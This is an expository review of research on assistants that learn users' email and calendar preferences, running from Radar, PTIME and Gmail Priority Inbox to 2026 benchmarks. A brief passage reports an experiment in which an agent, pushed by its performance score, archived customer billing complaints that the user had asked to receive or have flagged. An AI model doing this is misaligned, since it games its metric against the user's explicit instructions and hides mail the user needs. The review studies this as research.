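An algorithm first divided the network into closely connected groups. If Alice has labeled messages from Bob and Chris as important, and Dana belongs to their group, the program can treat Dana's first message as probably important. The program also measured each person's position in the network, such as how many people wrote to that person and whether he or she connected otherwise separate groups. Finally, it passed the importance of labeled messages to their recipients, then to the messages those recipients had sent, and so on until the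 scores stabilized. It mixed the original labels back in at every step so they continued to influence the scores.

The measure of error was the average distance between the predicted and the true level:

mean absolute error = sum of |true level − predicted level| / number of messages

If the true levels of three messages are 5, 2 and 3 and the program predicts 4, 2 and 5, the error is (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1. Adding the network features to a support vector machine that used words and addresses lowered the error from 0.85 to 0.74 when each user counted equally, and from 0.78 to 0.59 when the researchers pooled all the messages. The paper reports reductions of 14% and 31%, apparently because the researchers divided each improvement by the new error. As shares of the original error, the reductions are 12% and 24%. The pooled result also depends heavily on one person, who supplied 1,600 of the 2,875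 test messages.

The reduction in labeling is more impressive. With the network features, 40 labeled messages gave an error of 0.79, slightly lower than the error with 150 labeled messages without them. This could make the program usable for someone who would never label 150 messages.

Different users needed different features. For example, the number of people who wrote to a sender was highly informative for one user and nearly useless for another. SRI's interviews had found similar differences in how people schedule meetings. An average error of 0.7 is still large, since it could mean that seven messages in ten are one level off. The seven people who kept labeling may also have had more orderly habits than the 18 who did not.

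It is unclear whether Yoo and colleagues' work belonged to Radar. Their paper acknowledges DARPA contract NBCHD030010 but doesn't mention Radar. Dredze, Brooks and colleagues acknowledge contract NBCHD03001, probably the same number with a digit missing, but their work seems to have been closer to CALO. A second paper with the same main title, by Dredze, Wallach and colleagues (2008), lists the reply predictor as part of IRIS, a desktop program associated with CALO, although neither paper names CALO. Carnegie Mellon was also a CALO subcontractor, so the contract number alone isn't enough to determine which project paid for Yoo and colleagues' research.

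### Gmail's Priority Inbox

Google had far more mail to learn from than any university. On August 30, 2010, *Email overload?* (Aberdeen, 2010) announced Priority Inbox, a Gmail feature that separated important messages from the rest. Priority Inbox pooled evidence from millions of users, as Mitchell's group had proposed for calendars, then adjusted the result to each person.

*The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, by Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, explains how the program worked without asking users to label messages. It predicted the probability that a user would act on a message, such as by opening or answering it, within a limited time after delivery. It didn't learn from messages the user had no chance to see. The time limit was a matter of days, so users who took longer to deal with their mail provided no training examples.

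The program used logistic regression too, but the score that it converted into a probability had a shared part and a personal part:

s = (f₁g₁ + … + fₙgₙ) + (f₁w₁ + … + fₘwₘ)

Each f is a feature of the message, such as whether the user began the thread. All users share the weights g, and each user has their own weights w. The personal part can include extra features, so m is larger than n. Because the program kept the shared weights fixed while it learned the personal ones, the personal weights only had to represent how the user differed from others.

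Suppose the shared score starts at −1.5, gains 2 if the user began the thread and loses 2 if the message is a newsletter. Alice's account is new, so her personal weights are all zero. Over the next few weeks, she opens every issue of her professional society's newsletter, and the program learns a personal weight of 4 for that newsletter.

| Message | Shared score | Probability on the first day | Personal score after a few weeks | New probability |
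|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in a thread Alice began | 0.5 | 62% | 0 | 62% |
| Newsletter from a shop | −3.5 | 3% | 0 | 3% |
| Newsletter from her society | −3.5 | 3% | 4 | 62% |

On the first day, a purely personal model would give all three messages a score of 0 and a probability of 50%, so it could not rank them. The shared part already puts the reply first. It is wrong about the society's newsletter, but Alice's behavior has to correct only that assumption. To speed up such corrections, the program made larger adjustments for new users and gave more weight to messages that the user had marked as important or unimportant.

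After ranking a user's mail, Priority Inbox still had to decide how many messages to mark as important. Google's researchers found that people differed greatly in how much important mail they wanted, and that their actions did not reveal this preference. Priority Inbox therefore kept a separate threshold for each user and moved it when the user repeatedly corrected its markings in the same direction. The threshold thus relied on explicit feedback, while the rest of the model learned passively.

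On 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, the shared model was wrong 45% of the time. Personal weights reduced this to 38%, and adding personal thresholds reduced it to 31%. The threshold, a single number for each user, helped as much as all the personal weights together. The error rates are high because people mostly marked messages that the program had misclassified.

When the researchers judged importance by what users did with their mail, accuracy was about 80%. The program missed important messages three to four times as often as it marked unimportant ones as important. In 100 messages, that would be about 15 or 16 misses and 4 or 5 false alarms. But Aberdeen and colleagues thought many of the misses were not mistakes, because people also open mail they consider unimportant. A user may open a message only because it looks interesting, or leave one unanswered only because they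 are overwhelmed.

Accuracy was also two or three points higher among people who actively used Priority Inbox, which the researchers attributed to how it presented messages. People are more likely to open a message the program puts at the top, and opening it then counts as a correct prediction.

About 2,000 Google employees who used the feature spent 6% less time reading mail than colleagues who received similar amounts, and 13% less time reading unimportant mail. For someone who reads email for an hour a day, 6% is under four minutes. The paper doesn't mention random assignment, so part of the difference may come from who chose to use the feature.

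### Language models and the owner's own judgment

Language models can apply a user's written wishes without any training examples. In Outlook, Microsoft's Copilot marks each message as high, normal or low priority. Microsoft's *Prioritize my inbox* lists the factors it uses as the people on the thread, their job titles and the content. Users can add instructions such as "emails from my manager", according to Microsoft. Google's AI Inbox began reaching business users in the US in October 2026, according to Mehta (2026) in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*. It also uses the user's history. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* says it identifies important contacts from signals such as how often the user writes to them.

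Tests of systems that rank email often leave out the user's own judgment. *Argo* (Ray, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced the cost of labeling office email by importance, but its F1 scores measure agreement with another language model, GPT-4.1. The triage tasks in *EmailBench* (2026) include explicit instructions, such as moving all mail from certain automated senders to a folder. A model can follow such instructions perfectly without learning anything about what its user considers important.

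In *Measure Before You Train*, Lucca (2026) tested language models against one person's own labels, using 231 real emails in Italian and English from that person's inbox. A simple logistic regression trained on about 200 of the owner's labels was competitive with language models given no examples from the owner. Two outside readers also labeled 60 of the emails without seeing the owner's labels.

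| Decision | Always the most common answer | Trained on the owner's labels | Best language model | Outside readers' agreement with the owner (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of message | 57% | 79% | 74% | 0.81 and 0.86 |
| Urgency | 70% | 74% | 71% | 0.63 and 0.44 |
| Needs a reply | 74% | 83% | 81% | 0.15 and 0.05 |
| Can be ignored | 52% | 90% | 86% | 0.67 and 0.37 |

The trained classifier was the most accurate in every row, but its lead over the best language model was never statistically significant. The last column gives Cohen's κ for agreement between the readers and the owner, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They nearly always agreed about the type of message, but hardly at all about which messages needed a reply.

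The owner thought 18 of the 60 messages needed a reply, while each reader chose only five. Lucca concluded that the label reflects the owner's threshold for what deserves an answer. But if the readers had differed only in being stricter, all five of their messages should have been among the owner's 18, and κ would have been 0.35. The reported κ values imply that only three of one reader's choices and two of the other's were among the 18, compared with an average of 1.5 for random choices. Five messages per reader are too few to be sure, but the owner seems to have applied different criteria as well as a lower threshold.

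When Lucca scored the systems against the outside readers' labels instead, the trained classifier no longer ranked first on urgency, replies and messages to ignore, so part of its advantage had come from learning the owner's personal conventions. This is better evidence of learning one person's preferences than Radar's experiments could provide, although it comes from one inbox, and the owner made many of the labels by reviewing a model's suggestions. Lucca also tested only small and mid-size language models. A stronger model would probably understand the messages better, but it still could not find the owner's criteria in a message from someone else.

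A few written facts can make up for some of this missing information. One language model filed 28% of messages under the right project when given only the names of the owner's projects, and 68% when given a one-line description of each. The trained classifier filed 76% correctly. History helped most with identifying the sender's relationship to the owner, such as whether the sender was a client. Copying the relationship from another message with the same address was right 98.6% of the time, but it was possible for only 63% of messages. The best language model inferred the relationship correctly from the text 60% of the time.

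Accuracy did not show which system would serve the owner best. Of 68 messages that needed a reply or a task, the trained classifier ignored 12, while the language model Gemma 4 26B ignored only 3. But 19 of the 24 tasks that Gemma created were useless. Lucca combined these errors into one cost:

cost = c × missed messages + useless tasks + 0.5 × useless drafts + unimportant messages left in the inbox

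Here c is the penalty for a missed message divided by the penalty for a useless task. With their standard settings, the trained classifier had a lower total penalty than Gemma if c was below 6.7, and Gemma had the lower total above that. Tuning the classifier to ignore mail less readily reduced its misses from 12 to 7. With so few messages, none of the differences in total penalty among the leading systems was significant. As with Google's thresholds, the right balance depends on c, which the user may have to state.

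An agent can fail to follow clear instructions. In one test from *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), a user had asked to receive anything from customers and to have financially significant mail flagged, but the agent's performance score counted billing complaints against it. The agent archived all four complaints that it should have passed on or flagged. The experimenters created this conflict deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in an office.

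Another risk with long inboxes is that an agent may have to condense what it has read so far and can lose an instruction in the process. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studied this with an agent that had to wait for the user's approval before deleting mail. The deletion tool did not enforce the rule, so the user was protected only if the agent remembered it. In Radar, the approval step was built into the software.

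An agent with a long history to draw on can also rank email wrongly if it retrieves the wrong part of that history. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) describes an email summary that passed every check of its format and coverage but scored zero on all three checks of the user's preferences. The memory system had retrieved a record that conflicted with what the user wanted, and the agent used it to rank the messages.

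Sometimes even a complete and accurate history doesn't show what a user wants now. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) includes a test case about a user called Paula, who turns on strict email filtering after a missed invoice costs her a late fee, then drops it once she feels in control again. She goes through this cycle three times. Her only constant rule is that messages about her child's tuition must always reach her. An assistant could safely learn that rule from her history, but it would have to ask her how much filtering she wants this week.

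## PTIME's last evaluations and the calendar assistants that followed, 2008–2026

After the inconclusive results of 2007, SRI's team kept developing PTIME and tried to get people to use it for their everyday meetings. Yorke-Smith describes a later version in which a user might type "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim". PTIME turned each part of the request into a soft constraint, a condition that a schedule can violate but that lowers its score if it does. PTIME could therefore relax the time, the place and the participants if no schedule could meet every condition.

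PTIME then typically displayed ten candidate schedules, mixing the highest-scoring with more varied ones. Each was a complete schedule rather than a single time slot, because PTIME might move existing meetings to make room. The user picked one, and the learner compared it with the others and adjusted the preference model before the next request. Users could also add or change a detail and get a new list.

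The mix helped avoid lists whose options differed by only half an hour. It could also make some choices more informative. Suppose the first seven schedules on Alice's list are all in the morning and one of the last three is in the afternoon. If she takes the first one, she may like mornings or may have stopped reading. If she skips seven acceptable morning schedules to take the afternoon one, she isn't just taking the first acceptable option, so the learner has good reason to change its weights.

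### Emma

In *Emma* (2008), Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues presented a related assistant already deployed at SRI. It combined commercial calendar software with SRI's methods for scheduling, negotiation and personalization. According to Refanidis and Yorke-Smith's *On Scheduling Events and Tasks by an Intelligent Calendar Assistant*, Emma read all the participants' calendars, generated possible schedules and ranked them by the participants' preferences, taking into account how important each person was to the organizer. The organizer then chose a schedule, and the others could still reject the meeting.

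New users began by marking the hours of the week when they liked or disliked having meetings. They could also say whether they minded meetings at lunchtime and what kind of reminders they wanted, and rate the relative importance of eight factors: general preferences for days and times, rescheduling, start time, duration, overlaps, participants, location and other people's preferences.

The last seven closely match the criteria in PTIME's 2007 model. The first covers the favorite days and hours that matter most for under-constrained requests.

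Emma then refined this profile using the schedules users selected for their own meetings and their responses to other people's requests. The responses help most with people who rarely organize meetings. For example, someone who arranges two meetings a week and receives ten invitations would give the learner twelve observations instead of two. But an invitation usually offers only one time, so declining it is as ambiguous as the refusals that CMRadar counted.

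Overlapping meetings were also ambiguous evidence of a user's preferences. Emma allowed them, and Refanidis and Yorke-Smith list seven reasons people have them. Joining a videoconference during another meeting shows some tolerance for double-booking. But when a user blocks out a day to keep colleagues from filling it and then adds her own meetings, the overlap is not evidence of tolerance, because the block was never a commitment. A learner that treated both cases as accepted conflicts would underestimate how much she minds real conflicts.

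### Low adoption and a plan for more dialogue

Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues acknowledged in *Mixed-Initiative Negotiation* (2009) that PTIME had the same low adoption as earlier scheduling systems. They blamed the tendency of such systems to bypass the negotiation between people. Offices have their own, mostly unwritten, customs for arranging meetings, and a program that ignores them gets little use. In many offices, the organizer suggests some times by email, colleagues reply with restrictions and counter-proposals, and every round interrupts everyone's work.

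The team therefore wanted PTIME to assist with this exchange instead of replacing it. For example, if a colleague proposed three meeting times, PTIME might rate 9 a.m. on Tuesday as medium, 11 a.m. as low and 3 p.m. as unsuitable. It might then suggest 10 a.m., which its user would prefer to all three.

Berry and colleagues also wrote that learning had improved PTIME's ranking of meeting options. They cited a technical note from 2007, so the claim seems to come from the same period as the inconclusive results rather than from new tests. They thought learning was harder when the program may act alone, because observations are noisy and people's choices often depend on context.

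PTIME's designers chose to let it become more independent in stages. If it repeatedly observed a user declining back-to-back meetings, it would start to suggest declining them. If the user kept accepting the suggestion, PTIME might eventually decline such meetings automatically and notify the user. PTIME's designers wanted this evidence that the user agreed, whereas the MIT agent had moved from suggesting to acting when its own confidence passed a threshold.

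Even when a user repeatedly agrees with PTIME's suggestions, PTIME may not know the user's reasons. Suppose Alice declines five back-to-back meetings because they were all status updates, which she finds useless. If PTIME inferred that she disliked back-to-back meetings, its suggestions to decline would be right until a client asked for the hour after her team meeting. The designers therefore wanted PTIME to explain each suggestion by what it had learned, so that users could correct it. If PTIME said it thought Alice disliked back-to-back meetings, she could reply that she objected to the type of meeting, not the time. PTIME could learn more from that correction than from observing many more of her decisions.

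Users would also be able to give PTIME standing advice, such as always to accept a manager's requests or never to schedule a meeting after 4 p.m. without confirmation. With advice, an assistant doesn't have to collect examples slowly, but advice can go out of date or conflict with other advice. Berry and colleagues left open whether an assistant should ever override a user's advice. Theirs was a position paper, and much of what it described was still a plan.

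### Trying to measure the learning

CALO existed to study learning, so its tests focused on whether PTIME got better at adapting to its user. According to Yorke-Smith, the experiments measured how much learning improved PTIME's performance in a controlled simulation of a period of real use. *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems* (2016), which looks back on six years of this work, describes both positive and negative experiences from a significant attempt to quantify learning rigorously.

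Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Evaluating user-adaptive systems* that a basic difficulty was needing adequate data before they had a fully functional system in everyday use. A preference learner needs the choices people make about their own meetings, but busy people will entrust those meetings only to a program that already works reliably. The team had not realized at the start of the project how robust and usable PTIME would have to be.

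Simulated use avoids the delay, because participants can work through several weeks of requests in one session, but their choices have few consequences. If Alice has to schedule an imaginary client in a test, she may readily accept 5 p.m., although in real life she would have to find someone else to pick up her child. The learner would then receive many consistent examples of a preference she doesn't have.

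In 2011 PTIME's developers reported a broader evaluation of how useful people found the system. That was worth measuring for a program with an adoption problem, but like user satisfaction in 2007, it is weak evidence that PTIME was learning.

### What the team concluded about testing

One of Yorke-Smith's lessons is that judging a component by a test of the whole system can be misleading, and vice versa. Suppose, for example, that for four requests out of five, PTIME's search finds a schedule that satisfies everything, and any sensible weights put it first in the list of suggestions. For the other requests, learning raises the chance that the first suggestion is acceptable from 50% to 80%. Across all requests, that chance rises only from 90% to 96%.

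An evaluator would need about 280 requests with each version of the program for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, or about 40 if all the requests were over-constrained. So a test that isolates the preference model can detect a benefit that a test of the complete program would probably miss. But it is just as easy to overestimate the benefit from an isolated test. PLIANT had learned well from synthetic users, but in the office its users got lists of nearly identical times and booked some meetings by hand.

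Systems that adapt to their users need their own kinds of tests, because both the program and its users change during the test. Users may work faster in the fourth week just because they have got used to the program's screens. PTIME's evaluators therefore needed to compare it with a version that didn't learn, as Radar's researchers had done.

Yorke-Smith argues that tests in real use are necessary when a laboratory can't reproduce the factors that affect people's behavior. Several of PTIME's problems involved such factors. In a simulated test, participants have no reason to enter a meeting directly in their ordinary calendar, and no colleague ignores a request for two days and then rejects every option. Tests in real use are much harder to arrange, though, because the software has to work with people's existing calendars and with colleagues who don't have PTIME. CALO also needed evidence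 of learning, while users presumably wanted to arrange a meeting and get back to work.

The last lesson is that ease of adoption determines whether an evaluation in real use succeeds. If few people use the system, it has few choices to learn from. Low adoption can also distort the results. Suppose 50 people try an assistant, and in the first week 10 rate its usefulness at 6 out of 7 and the other 40 rate it at 3, for an average of 3.6. If those 40 then stop using it, the average rises to 6 even though the program has learned nothing.

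### Simple help

In *Designing for Usability of an Adaptive Time Management Assistant*, Weber and Yorke-Smith (2009) studied what kinds of assistance the intended users were interested in, how they scheduled their meetings and how they liked to receive reminders, then used the findings to redesign the system. They concluded that usability matters for getting people to adopt a program and keep using it, and that developers shouldn't neglect a simple problem just because it doesn't need complex artificial intelligence.

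Simple features such as reminders may help a preference learner indirectly. If Alice wants a reminder ten minutes before each meeting, she can choose that setting once and benefit on the first day, while the learner might need months of her choices before she notices any difference. Useful reminders could keep her using the program during those months, which would give the learner data. The study shows that a learning assistant also has to be worth using for other reasons, but not that people wanted reminders instead of learning.

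### From spin-offs to language models

CALO led to several spin-offs, including Siri, according to *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems*. Another SRI spin-off, Tempo, released a calendar app for the iPhone in 2013, and Salesforce bought the company in 2015.

Common calendar programs can now find times when everyone in a group appears to be free. *Togedule* (2025) points out that people still have to confirm the final time, often by voting, because they don't record all their appointments or disclose all their preferences. The same missing information had made CMRadar's counts of refusals unreliable twenty years earlier.

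Language models have one clear advantage over PTIME: they start with general expectations about which meetings matter. If a user skipped PTIME's setup screens, it gave all seven criteria equal weight. A language model can guess from the titles of two meetings that a grant deadline matters more than a routine status update. The newer tests measure whether such a model can also learn how one person differs from those general expectations.

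#### A year of calendar conflicts

CalConflictBench, from *PEARL*, is the closest test to PTIME's original problem. The researchers interviewed people in several occupations and studied real calendars and organization charts. They then created ten synthetic users in two organizations and gave each user priorities based on their role, such as sensitivity to deadlines or duties toward staff. The models had to infer these priorities from 104 calendar conflicts spread over a year, with feedback after every decision.

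In the main test, each conflict involved five events scheduled for the same time, and the model had to accept exactly one. It had access to the organization chart, the current calendar and the previous 20 rounds. The error reduction rate in the table compares the last quarter of the year with the first, so a rate of 10% means that a model's error rate fell by a tenth.

| System | Errors, first 25 decisions | Errors, all 104 decisions | Error reduction rate |
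|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 35% | 9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 38% | 35% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 38% | 9% |
| Agent with added memory | 37% | 40% | −16% |

Choosing at random among five events would be wrong 80% of the time, so the models did fairly well from the beginning. They improved little after that, even though each received far better evidence than PTIME ever had. Every conflict was over-constrained and had one correct answer, which the models found out afterward. A year of these answers supplies 416 pairwise preferences, none of which result from satisficing. Showing the models more past rounds did not reliably help.

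One explanation is that most of the correct answers came from general knowledge about offices and job titles, and that the models learned little about each person, a distinction also drawn in the Radar experiments. The models tested were from 2025, and later ones may do better.

The researchers also trained an agent for this task using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions. The agent kept a short list of strategies in plain language, such as which attendees or topics take priority, and could revise it every round. The rewards favored working out the user's priorities in the early rounds of the simulated year and applying them consistently in later rounds. The agent's error rate fell by 76% from the first quarter to the last, and its average error rate was 55% lower than that of the strongest alternative.

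So the evidence was sufficient, and the other models had failed to use it. But the same program generated the conflicts for both training and testing. The trained agent may have learned what kinds of priorities this program gives its users, which would make each new user much easier to understand. An office worker's priorities might not fit any of those patterns.

#### What to infer and what to ask

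PTIME's designers avoided asking many questions because they thought interruptions would annoy people. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current agents can identify when a question is necessary. Suppose Alice asks her phone's assistant to book her usual restaurant for tomorrow. The assistant can find the restaurant in her past reservations, but they don't show what time she wants to eat tomorrow or how many guests are coming.

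The benchmark has 130 such tasks across 26 apps, all for one invented person with a history of 3,051 events. Each missing detail is either in the history or known only to the user. A language model plays the user, answering the agent's questions but volunteering nothing else.

The researchers judged the questions by recall and precision. If the agent asks Alice for the time and the name of the restaurant, it obtains one of the two details that only she can supply, so its recall is 50%. One of its two questions is unnecessary, so its precision is also 50%. The table shows four of the seven agents in the test.

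| Agent | Required actions completed | Correct details, from history | Correct details, from user only | Recall of questions | Precision of questions | Fully successful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 76% | 51% | 44% | 66% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 69% | 40% | 24% | 77% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 86% | 73% | 39% | 16% | 75% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80% | 68% | 21% | 11% | 71% | 30% |

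The agents operated the apps well but often made the wrong choices for the individual user. Even the best agent asked a question in only about one task out of three on average, although 58.5% of the tasks required at least one. Adding a separate phase for clarifying questions raised both recall and the success rate, but more of the questions were unnecessary. PTIME's designers worried about this tradeoff too, although these agents clearly asked too few questions.

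The scores for details from the history are probably higher than they would be for a real person. When the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, the people who prepared the tasks revised the history until it supported a clear answer. *AdaptArena* (2026), which has a similar design, includes 480 web tasks for ten invented people. Reviewers checked that each task became unambiguous once an agent inferred the right preference from the history.

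These tests measure whether an agent can find a clear pattern in a long record. PTIME often had only a few choices to learn from, with no clear pattern among them. If Alice had made five choices, all for requests with plenty of free slots, the best response might be to say that there isn't yet enough evidence to tell which compromises she prefers.

Another way to deal with sparse evidence is to combine clues from different activities. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) describes a method that keeps a single hypothesis about what a user prefers and revises it only after checking the revision against the accumulated history. The method can apply this hypothesis to kinds of choices missing from that history. For example, someone who always picks early flights and early gym classes might also like early meetings. PTIME couldn't use such evidence because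 it learned its weights only from scheduling. The inference is riskier, though, since the person may take early flights only because they are cheap.

#### When the preference has changed

CAP's users kept the same habits for about four months, after which its rules became misleading. Li, Paranjape and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to study how often preferences change (*HorizonBench*, 2026). Participants described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again afterwards. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some people may have answered differently without their preferences having changed, but the shifts are large, and a program that learns from a few choices a week would have little to learn from in two weeks.

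The researchers then generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. An event in a user's life could change a preference without the user stating the new one. In one example, a woman who likes philosophical discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct answers. Similarly, Alice might mention that her child has started taking the bus home, and an attentive human assistant would wonder whether she still needs to keep late afternoons free.

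Each of the 4,245 questions offered five responses. When a preference had changed, one of the responses usually matched the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. On average, 29% of the models' mistakes were outdated answers, and every model was above the 25% expected if mistakes had been spread evenly. Every model was also less accurate on changed preferences than on stable ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

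These differences are consistent but small. The models had nearly as much trouble with preferences that had stayed the same, so most of their errors had some cause other than changing preferences. The overall scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models, some of them among the 25, had answered wrongly without the history.

A smaller experiment with newer models isolated the problem better by removing everything except the relevant conversations for 200 questions about changed preferences. GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points. The models could use the new preference when it was stated, but often failed to infer it from the event. People found this inference easier. In a check of 60 questions, human readers saw the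 old preference and the conversation about the event, and most of them agreed on the intended new preference for 87% of the questions.

Searching the history for relevant passages reduced accuracy. With one common search method, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52% to 42%. A search for passages about meeting times won't find Alice's remark about the bus, because the remark doesn't mention meetings.

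PTIME could not have used Alice's remark either, because it learned only from her selections. She would have had to choose enough late meetings to outweigh months of earlier choices. A language model can make the correction after one sentence, which is an advance, but for now Alice may have to say explicitly that she is free after 4 p.m.

#### When words and behavior disagree

PTIME combined stated and learned preferences by gradually giving the learned ones more weight. This works if people's choices are a better guide to what they want than what they said during setup. But suppose Alice tells her assistant to keep Fridays free, then accepts a Friday meeting every week because her boss asks for one. PTIME's formula would slowly replace her stated wish with a preference for Friday meetings, even though she may want more help protecting her Fridays.

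*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* collects 541 cases in which a person's records conflict and don't support a single answer. In 227, two to four sources contradict one another. Another 193 involve behavior that differs by context, and 121 involve people who go back and forth, like Paula with her email filter. A formula that always favors the newest record, or the most frequent behavior, would give a definite but unjustified answer in every case.

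A current instruction is easier to interpret. Ning and colleagues included 11 tasks in which the user's request contradicts an established habit, such as when someone who usually takes the cheapest ride asks for a premium one for a special trip. The agent should follow the instruction without concluding that the user has stopped caring about price. PTIME's learner would have made a similar mistake if it had counted every visitor's interview schedule as a personal preference.
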